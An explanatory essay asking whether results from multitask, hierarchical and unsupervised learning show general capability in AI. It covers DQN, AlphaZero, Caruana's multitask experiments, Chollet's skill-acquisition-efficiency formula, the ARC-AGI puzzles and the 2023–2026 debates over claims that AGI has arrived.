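# Do Multitask, Hierarchical and Unsupervised Learning Results Show Early General Capability in AI?

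## What it means for one system to learn many tasks

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting internal numbers, called parameters, in response to data. Engineers long built each AI system for one job, whether by machine learning or by hand. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments, and IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess. Researchers have also tried for decades to get many abilities out of a single system. They have trained one network on several tasks together, trained networks on raw data before setting any task, split problems into levels, and bred learners by variation and selection. Some of the resulting systems perform hundreds of tasks. Researchers disagree about whether this shows general capability, meaning the ability to perform or learn tasks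 across many domains, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because writers use the words "task", "supervision" and "system" differently.

### Tasks and supervision

*Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning*, a survey by Yu, Dai and colleagues (2024), defines a task in terms of a domain. A domain is a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution over them, such as photographs and how often each kind appears. A task is a set of possible outputs together with a function from inputs to outputs. On a domain of photographs, "cat or dog?" is one task and "how many animals?" is another. The survey then restates the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition of learning. A program learns from experience, with respect to a set of tasks and a measure of performance, if its measured performance at those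 tasks improves with the experience. If the set contains only one task, this is single-task learning.

The definition doesn't specify how finely to divide an activity into tasks. Unlocking an iPhone with Face ID is one task to the phone's owner, but Yu and colleagues count it as two, locating the face and identifying the person. A count of tasks therefore means little unless we know how different the tasks are.

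The same input can call for different outputs. A paragraph of English might need translating or summarising, so the text alone doesn't determine the right output. Radford, Wu and colleagues express this in terms of probability in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-2. A single-task system estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input, while a general system should estimate p(output | input, task). Engineers can build the task into the architecture, for instance with a separate output layer for each task, or write it into the input as words, such as "translate to French" followed by the English text.

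Task-specific supervision is whatever people supply for one particular task. The most familiar form is labels, which give the right answer for each example. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, which serves the same purpose. Programmers usually define the reward for only one domain, as AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 Stanford report, notes. People can also demonstrate a task, describe it in an instruction, give the network an output layer for it, or decide to include it in the training set. The last two are easy to overlook because they don't look like teaching.

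"Without supervision" is therefore a matter of degree. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor GPT-3, describes tests of the model under three conditions, all with its parameters fixed. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, the one-shot prompt added one worked example, and the few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 respectively. The paper notes in a footnote that "zero-shot transfer" had become ambiguous, since some writers used it for any test without parameter updates, even when the prompt contained demonstrations.

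A model given only an instruction, with no examples, may still rely on help from its earlier training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that zero-shot ability improves particularly after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later phase of training in which people's judgments of the model's answers supply the reward. Ordinary web text also contains demonstrations of tasks. Radford and colleagues found sentences in their training data that give a French phrase and then its English translation, though nobody had labelled them for a translation task.

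### One algorithm, one network, untrained tasks

"One system learned many tasks" can mean three quite different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

It can mean that one learning algorithm, started afresh each time, succeeds at many tasks. DQN, short for deep Q-network, is the standard example. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), applied it to 49 video games for the Atari 2600 console. The network takes in the four most recent screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and puts out one number for each available action. That number, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards the target

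r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next possible actions a′ and γ, the discount on later reward, was 0.99. Two devices keep the process stable. The algorithm trains on a random sample of stored past moves, so that consecutive frames do not dominate, and it computes the targets from an older copy of the network that it refreshes only now and then.

Mnih and colleagues chose the settings through an informal search on five of the games and kept them fixed for the rest. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, which ranged from boxing to car racing. It did badly at games that need long-range planning, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

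The experimenters trained a separate network on each game, so the network that played *Breakout* had never played *Boxing*. Each network trained for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. For each game, the experimenters also supplied the screen images, the score, the number of available actions and the number of remaining lives. The score is a task-specific reward that the game's designers had already written.

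AlphaZero has the same structure. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a program from the company DeepMind that learns board games from their rules and from playing against itself. Its network turns a position into a list of move probabilities **p** and a single number v, the expected result. Before each move a search simulates lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates as likely and good and that the search has seldom tried, and returns its own, better-informed move probabilities **π**. When the game ends with result z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), training reduces the quantity

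(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third discourages large parameters θ. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, the champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess). It also beat an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 games to 40.

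Silver and colleagues used almost identical settings for all three games, adjusting only the amount of random exploration to suit the usual number of legal moves. However, they trained a separate instance for each game, starting from random parameters. Training took roughly 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, according to DeepMind's *AlphaZero* page, and training on one game did not shorten training on another. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Plaat (2020) explains that the design is general, but a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. AI100 had made the same distinction between the general method behind DeepMind's earlier Go programs and the narrow player it produced. DQN and AlphaZero are strong evidence that one algorithm can master many tasks, but no evidence that one network can.

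A separate claim is that a single network, with a single set of parameters, can perform many tasks. DeepMind's Gato, for example, plays Atari games, captions images and controls a robot arm. Success of this kind shows that a network can learn some tasks without ruining its performance on others. It doesn't show that the network uses anything in common across the tasks, since a large enough network could store several hundred unrelated skills separately.

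The most demanding claim concerns tasks absent from training, and testing it requires holding a task out. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) describes such a test with networks that, like AlphaZero's, output move probabilities and an expected result. A network trained on minishogi, a small-board version of shogi, had a win rate of 97% at full shogi with no training on it. But similar names and boards did not reliably predict what would transfer. Diagonal Hex and Hex are both games about connecting the sides of a board, yet many networks transferred from Diagonal Hex to Hex, even after further training on Hex, won far fewer than half their games against networks trained on Hex alone.

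Testing on held-out tasks is harder with language models, because the training data may contain nearly any task in some form. The GPT-3 paper's terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" deliberately leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, quotes the GPT-3 paper on this point because many practitioners talk as if in-context learning (picking up a task from the prompt) always meant learning something new.

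### Four ways to get many abilities from one learner

Multitask learning trains one model on several tasks at once, with some or all of the parameters shared. The classic account is Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997), though Caruana had used the name in a 1993 paper, also titled *Multitask Learning*, and says in the 1997 paper that networks with several outputs came earlier. Caruana starts with four separate networks that have the same inputs and one output each, so none can use what another learns. In a single network with four outputs and one shared layer of hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output), a feature that forms for one task becomes available to the others.

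In Caruana's example, a network receives one line of pixels from a simulated road image and must predict which way to steer. Without changing the images, he added eight further outputs, including the position of the road's edges, the number of lanes and the brightness of the surface. Steering error fell by about 16% against the best single-task network and 28% against the average one. To find out why, he ran a shuffle test, randomly reassigning the extra answers among the training images. The advantage disappeared, so it had come from the information in the related tasks and not from a side effect of having more outputs. Caruana describes the extra tasks as an inductive bias, a reason for the learner to prefer some hypotheses over others. In this case, it prefers hypotheses that explain several tasks together.

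Caruana trained a network on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to rank patients by their risk of dying, using what a doctor would know before admission. The records also held 35 laboratory results that arrive only after admission, too late to serve as inputs, so he used them as extra outputs. With these outputs added, the network made 5–10% fewer errors in picking out low-risk patients, though the improvement was statistically significant at only three of the five thresholds tested.

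The extra tasks in these experiments were meant to improve performance on a main task, not to produce a general learner, and the network's answers to them could be discarded afterwards. The extra tasks also required more supervision. In a third experiment, on recognising doors, a person clicked on each feature in each image with a mouse. Multitask learning in its original form therefore lets tasks share what a network learns from supervision, and it is not evidence that a network can learn without supervision.

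In unsupervised learning, a system trains on data that nobody has labeled, and the data themselves supply the right answers. AI100 gives the example of predicting the next word after "I really enjoyed reading your". "Book" is likely and "bicycle" is not, and the original text shows which word came next. Many researchers call this variety self-supervised learning. It usually serves as pretraining, a broad first phase of training that comes before any particular task.

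In hierarchical learning a higher level sets goals or plans and a lower level carries out the steps. A household robot might have an upper level that chooses "fetch a cup" and then "fill it", and a lower level that turns each choice into movements of the arm. The hope is that "fetch a cup" will be useful again when the job is laying the table. (The word "hierarchical" also describes networks that process an image in successive layers, as DQN does, which is a different matter.)

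Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates, vary them and retain those that score best. To evolve a walking robot, an engineer could start with a hundred random controllers, measure how far each one walks, copy the best ten with small random changes, and repeat. The engineer doesn't need to demonstrate walking but still has to choose the score, and distance walked is as specific to its task as the points in an Atari game.

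### The inference at issue

The case for early general capability, whichever method produced the system, tends to run like this:

1. One system performs many tasks.
2. Nobody taught it each of those tasks separately.
3. So it has an ability that is not tied to any particular task.
4. So that ability will extend to further tasks.

DQN meets the first step only if "system" means the algorithm. The general ability in the third step would then belong to a training procedure that still needs a new reward and weeks of play for every new game. The second step depends on how much counts as teaching, which is hard to decide for a model that has read thousands of translations. The third step may not follow from the second, because the system could instead hold many separate skills, each with its own source in the training data. The fourth step is a prediction that can be tested on held-out tasks, but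 it does not specify how different those tasks can be from the ones already learned. This matters because, in the game networks, a skill that carries over to one neighbouring game can hurt performance in another.

Researchers hold three views on whether learning many tasks shows general ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argues that it does, because leading language models already perform competently on new tasks they weren't trained for. Others reject the inference from many skills to a general ability, using the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is no general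 ability to look for, because human intelligence is itself a specialised adaptation and "general" is the wrong word for it.

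## The view that general capability is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not base their case on multitask learning, which they write "yields only narrow intelligence" because engineers have still chosen the tasks in advance. By this standard, even a network that masters several hundred chosen tasks is narrow. In their view, ChatGPT, Bard and the other chatbots of 2023 were new because a user could describe in ordinary words a task no engineer had foreseen, and often get a competent result.

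Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five ways in which these models were general. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, and they could do many kinds of work, from summarising to customer support. Some took in sound and video as well as text and images. They conversed in dozens of languages, and could translate between some pairs of languages without any example translations in the training data. They could also pick up a task from the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasise this last ability most, because it extends a model's range from whatever appeared in the training data to anything a person can describe. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", which the prompt defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. "Good" and "evil" are one such pair.

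### The argument

They conclude that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had already arrived in a weak form. They admit that these models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases, so the models could count as general only if breadth and skill are separate dimensions. Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, which quotes Agüera y Arcas, illustrates the distinction by contrasting a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. The 2023 essay makes the same point with ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but engineers could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which gave it a general usefulness that earlier calculating machines lacked.

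The argument also depends on the premise that predicting text requires many abilities. Musser's article supplies this premise, which the 2023 essay leaves unstated. A language model trains on one task, predicting the next word, much as a chess engine trains only on chess. Agüera y Arcas holds that predicting words is special because doing it well takes more than grammar. Completing "the capital of Australia is" takes geography, and "17 + 25 =" takes arithmetic. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

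In people, language can be separated from reasoning. Brain damage can take away a person's language and leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division. Even if he is right, the fact that prediction rewards many abilities doesn't show that a model acquires all of them. Training lowers the average error over an enormous body of text, and that average can fall a long way while the model stays bad at tasks that rarely appear in it.

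In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas goes further and argues that intelligence is prediction, both in the first self-replicating molecules and in software. Language models are therefore intelligent and not an imitation of intelligence, according to an introduction to an interview with him from MIT's Poggio Lab. On that definition, the premise hardly needs evidence, but it is also less informative about which tasks a particular model can do.

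The last premise is that people can ask a model for an open-ended range of things. Where the model is weak, it can use other software, so language gives it access to abilities the network lacks. If all these premises hold, then, as Agüera y Arcas says in Musser's article, "We got AGI when we started to have language," well before the models were good at much.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) replied within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, recalling earlier cases of misplaced optimism about AI, such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. That record is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't bear on any of the premises.

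### Breadth and skill in the "Levels of AGI"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, drew the two dimensions as a grid. The rows give the level of performance and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. To count as general, a system must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These are some of their placements as of September 2023:

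| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowd-work services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; leading language models at short essays and simple coding | none |
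| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

Morris and colleagues put the calculator at level 0 because they don't count it as AI, regardless of its skill at arithmetic. Their example of a narrow system with superhuman skill is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. ChatGPT is only one level above the calculator, but it is in the column for general systems.

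Language models appear twice in the grid, as narrow systems at level 2 and as general ones at level 1. This follows from the definition of generality, which is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. If p(t) is a system's performance on task t and θ is the target, then

breadth(θ) = the share of tasks t for which p(t) ≥ θ.

Raising the target θ can only reduce breadth or leave it unchanged, so the two dimensions are not fully independent. The ChatGPT of 2023 was broad when measured against an unskilled person, but competent at only a handful of things when measured against the median skilled adult. "General though weak" is a coherent description, but it depends on the target, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig need a low target for their claim to hold.

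Morris and colleagues agree with the 2023 essay that generality is crucial, but they reply, roughly, that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet general at a useful level. They place the essay's notion of AGI at level 1 and say that level 2 is probably the best match for many existing definitions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which level should be called AGI.

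### The claim from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

People linked prediction to general ability before ChatGPT existed. In February 2019, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the model as a step toward general intelligence. A machine learning researcher had written to him that GPT-2 only matched patterns and produced a "slurry" of the internet. In the essay, which the SSC Podcast (2019) also carried, Alexander answered that people do the same. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a more careful one changes some of the words, and the most careful keeps only the idea, which nobody calls plagiarism. He thought GPT-2 blended its source text in this way, though less finely than a person does.

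Alexander's evidence was partly a theory of the brain as a prediction machine and partly GPT-2's writing. Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, a companion essay, reprints a battle scene that GPT-2 generated from one sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking orcs. The scene includes Aragorn and Gandalf, whom the prompt had not mentioned, and follows the conventions of the genre. It also places Gimli "in the thick of the battle" while stating that he took no part in it, and is inconsistent about whether there is one Ring or two. Alexander concluded that modelling language requires modelling the world. The sample is consistent with that conclusion, but a model that had learned which names go together and little about battles could also have produced it. He claimed that GPT-2 was a step toward general intelligence, and the companion essay proposes no threshold for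 reaching it.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, made the larger claim that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete AGI. The evidence was a long series of trials of an early version of the model in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who described it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. The Microsoft researchers called their own approach subjective and informal, and they reported that GPT-4 was weak at planning, one of the abilities in that definition.

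By February 2026, the claim had appeared without the qualifiers "early" or "incomplete". In a comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to data science, argued that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. They used a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, explains that they looked for breadth across domains and strong performance within each. They did not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

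Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study at UC San Diego, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual people as human. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models meet the lower two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

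Philosophers replied at once in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition seems to shift partway through. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but they say it is biased towards humans to object that language models have no bodies. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains about a shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and objects to the question even more than to the answer.

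Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. He wrote that a big enough look-up table could in principle give the right output for every input, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* likewise traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, which it describes as the assumption that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Whether a table could be intelligent matters less if the question is only what a system can do. The example is still relevant to that question, because the table can only handle requests whose answers were stored in advance. The practical version of Maudlin's objection is to ask how many of a model's successes were already in its training data in some form.

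Chen and colleagues also respond to the objection that models need far more data than a child does. They write that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is as good a player as one who took one year. This is true of chess skill, but it answers the objection only if intelligence is the skill itself and not the speed of acquiring it. People who define intelligence as efficient learning would disagree.

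OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he singled out Astra's ability to control a user's computer and work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. He also pointed to its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, though the foundation behind the test said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

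OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports that Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is clear, but neither score marks a threshold for general capability. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's statement as a claim about how people will look back on the period, rather than a report that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and it had passed.

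Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote days later that "AGI has arrived". He cited rapid progress in AI and the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI used to train Astra, according to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year, and that he had cited the popularity of AI agents in the first. None of the reasons he gave is evidence about the range of tasks a model can do.

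Neither man defined AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard that Morris and colleagues match to level 4 of their grid. The 2023 essay's standard is at level 1. Agüera y Arcas and Brockman both say that AGI is here, but they disagree on whether it arrived with the first large language models or with Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

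### Open-ended requests and open-ended successes

The original argument is weakest where it infers what a model can do from what people can ask it. People can type any request into a text box, including ones the model will get wrong. They could also type anything to Mitsuku, an older chatbot that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention, which relied on changes of subject and canned passages. So the freedom to ask anything can't be what made the 2023 models general. The equiantonyms prompt has the same gap, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the request but don't report how any model answered it.

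Elsewhere in the essay, they make the stronger claim that leading models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, that can be expressed in natural language and that has a measurable result. The argument depends on this empirical claim. Morris and colleagues disputed it at the time, rating the same models no better than "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and questions of fact. Some of that judgment is now out of date, as Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

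The comparison with ENIAC makes the step look safer than it is. Mathematicians can prove, without testing a machine on a sample of jobs, that loops and conditional instructions are enough to carry out any procedure a modern computer can, given sufficient memory and time. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig note that neural networks, suitably stacked, can perform the same calculations as any program, but a given network may not have learned to do so. In the Daily Nous discussion, Kenny Easwaran doubts that Alan Turing would have applied his exact concept of universality for computation to intelligence.

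Without a proof, one has to sample tasks and generalise. Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list everything a general system should do, and propose a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. They would treat a system as general at a given level, for practical purposes, if it passed most of the benchmark at that level, including new tasks. They don't specify the share it must pass, but guess that it is very high and below 100%. Showing that a system falls short is easier, since it takes only tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. One or two such failures would prove little, because every person has gaps too, but a large and varied set would seriously weaken the claim of generality.

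The choice of sample matters as well. When a person passes a law exam, we assume they have related abilities that the exam didn't test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn against assuming the same of a model, because developers often tune models narrowly to the kinds of question on the exam. Their warning weakens the *Nature* comment's appeal to fairness. An olympiad medal can be weaker evidence of wide ability in a model than in a student, depending on how each prepared.

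AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, compared the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. It reviewed proposals including psychometric tests, the Coffee Test (making coffee in a stranger's kitchen), the Employment Test (doing the jobs people do for pay), robotics and driving. It also reviewed ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage chose to be very different from one another. The two consider success on eight of them strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

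Several of these dimensions had no direct result for Astra. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, AGI Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. The same was true of the Lovelace Test, in which a system must produce something its designers cannot explain from its design.

Astra's available results varied widely. Besides its FrontierMath score, it got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The model accepts all of these tasks as written requests, yet its lowest success rate is less than half its highest. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the spread doesn't show that Astra is narrow. But it does show that being able to give the model a task is weak evidence that the model will complete it.

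AGI Society also distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proposed proof is therefore evidence about what OpenAI's systems can do together, but only the formalisation and verification are evidence about what Astra can do.

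## The view that many skills are not general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, rejects the idea that performing many tasks shows general ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, his 2019 paper, argues that developers can produce skill at any fixed set of tasks by supplying data or building in knowledge. DQN, for example, played each Atari game for the equivalent of 38 days, while programmers write rules of thumb into chess programs. Either way, the system's score depends heavily on what its developers supplied. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, this "masks a system's own generalization power".

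Chollet therefore regards intelligence as a process and skill as its product, so even a long list of skills doesn't measure intelligence unless we also know what the system needed in order to acquire them.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet's formula for intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency is, in simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ].

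The evaluator chooses a weight for the value of each task. Chollet expresses the other quantities relative to the information in a solution, which he measures as the length of the shortest program that performs the task to the required standard.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples leave out. It depends on how much one would have to add to the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples to turn it into a full solution. If the test only repeats the training examples, nothing needs adding and the difficulty is zero.

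Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before it starts on the task. Experience is the information it receives while learning that is relevant to the task and that it doesn't already have. Photographs of cats, for example, don't count as experience of chess. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again each time it receives it, so a slow learner accumulates a large amount of experience.

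Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real tasks, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The formula is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests. It also does not account for how much computing power a system uses.

### What a score predicts for task 101

Suppose two systems, A and B, both score 90% on the same 100 tasks, but A studied a million examples of each task and B studied ten. To apply the formula with invented numbers, let every task have a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and let both systems have priors of 0.1. If A's experience is 5.9, its intelligence is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 5.9) = 0.1. If B's experience is 0.5, its intelligence is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, which is ten times A's despite their identical test scores.

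Now suppose someone gives both systems task 101 with ten examples. B has learned a hundred tasks from ten examples each, so we can expect it to score about 90% again if task 101 is similar to the others. A's record supports a similar forecast only if A gets a million examples. Nobody has tested A with ten, so we don't know that it would fail, and it may have learned things from the first hundred tasks that make the next one easier. To find out, the experimenters would need A's scores after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and they would need to know whether A learned the hundredth task faster than the first.

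B's record can also be misleading. If its developers had built in a rule for each of the 100 tasks, B might have used the ten examples only to select the right rule, and it would then fail on a 101st task. The formula therefore counts priors as well as experience.

The limiting case is a look-up table that stores the answer to every test question in the 100 tasks and so scores 100%. Because the stored examples cover the whole test, generalisation difficulty is zero, and so is the table's intelligence. The table can't answer task 101 because it has no entry for it. Tim Maudlin's imaginary table, which has an answer for every input, could handle any new task, but any real table is incomplete.

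A language model that picks up a task from ten examples in a prompt could be more like A or more like B, depending on how many similar examples it read in pretraining.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a test designed to limit how much priors and experience can help. Each task shows typically two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours.

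In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain that every task is unique, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The tasks need no language or factual knowledge. They draw only on concepts that Chollet and colleagues consider innate in people, such as object persistence, simple counting and symmetry.

Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks can be solved with a single rule, such as that coloured objects fall to the bottom of the grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines more ideas in each task. One of its puzzles contains several coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, along with other shapes that also have holes. The solver has to count the holes in each shape and give it the colour of the rectangle with the same number. The rectangles act as a colour key only within this puzzle, so the solver has to work out their meaning from the example pairs.

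For several years, the results on ARC-AGI-1 favoured Chollet's view. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20%. By early 2024, language models had been scaled up more than 10,000-fold and had gained many skills, but the best ARC-AGI-1 score was only about 34%. Scores rose when teams let their systems adapt to each puzzle while solving it, either by searching for a solution or by training further on the puzzle's examples. The top entry in the 2024 competition reached 55.5%. Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task.

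ARC-AGI-1 was also flawed because many of its tasks could be solved by brute-force search, which means trying huge numbers of small programs until one fits the examples. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly this way. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, notes that such search can work because most of the tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning.

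Brute-force search is also awkward for the formula. A search program needs only the two to five examples that a person gets, so it looks like a very efficient learner unless its programmers' choice of building blocks counts as a large prior. Yet Chollet and colleagues do not regard such solutions as evidence of progress towards AGI. They evidently care about computation as well as data, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots each system's score against its cost per task.

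ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for the models of the time. In May 2025, o3 at its medium setting scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues had tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. On average, 75% of attempts at each of these tasks succeeded. The winner of the 2025 competition, which limits entrants to modest hardware, scored 24%. By June 2026, the top model was above the human average. LLM Stats' score tracker, *ARC-AGI v2*, lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1%.

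These scores are evidence that models can infer new rules from a few examples, but they don't establish how far this ability extends beyond grids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. Developers can also train models on the format, since ARC Prize publishes a set of tasks for that purpose.

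Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, give another reason for caution. Their program AlexNot contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that describe the grids, using hand-built detectors for basic patterns. It scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with 30 seconds of processor time per task. That is far above o3's 3%, though o3 was tested on a different set of tasks. A version of the method also rediscovered equations from scientific data, so it isn't limited to grids. But AlexNot can't hold a conversation or summarise a letter. A system can evidently beat another at these puzzles while having a much smaller range of skills.

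### Marcus, Bach and Goertzel

The argument over counting skills became heated in 2022, when DeepMind announced Gato, a network that could perform many tasks. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, claimed that such systems now needed only scale to reach AGI. Marcus replied in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* that AI had "lost its way" by no longer looking to natural intelligence for ideas. He called de Freitas's position "scaling-über-alles" (scaling above all) and defined AGI as AI at least as good, resourceful and wide-ranging as human intelligence. Gato had a kind of range, but Marcus didn't think larger models and datasets would make such systems resourceful.

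Loukides (2022), in *Closer to AGI?*, asked whether a general intelligence would need thousands of abilities or millions, and whether anyone could list them. Gato had just over 600 and was usually worse at each than a model built for that purpose. If nobody can list all the abilities needed, training on tasks one by one cannot cover them, and a general system would have to handle some tasks it was not trained on. Gato's 600 abilities are little evidence of whether it could do so.

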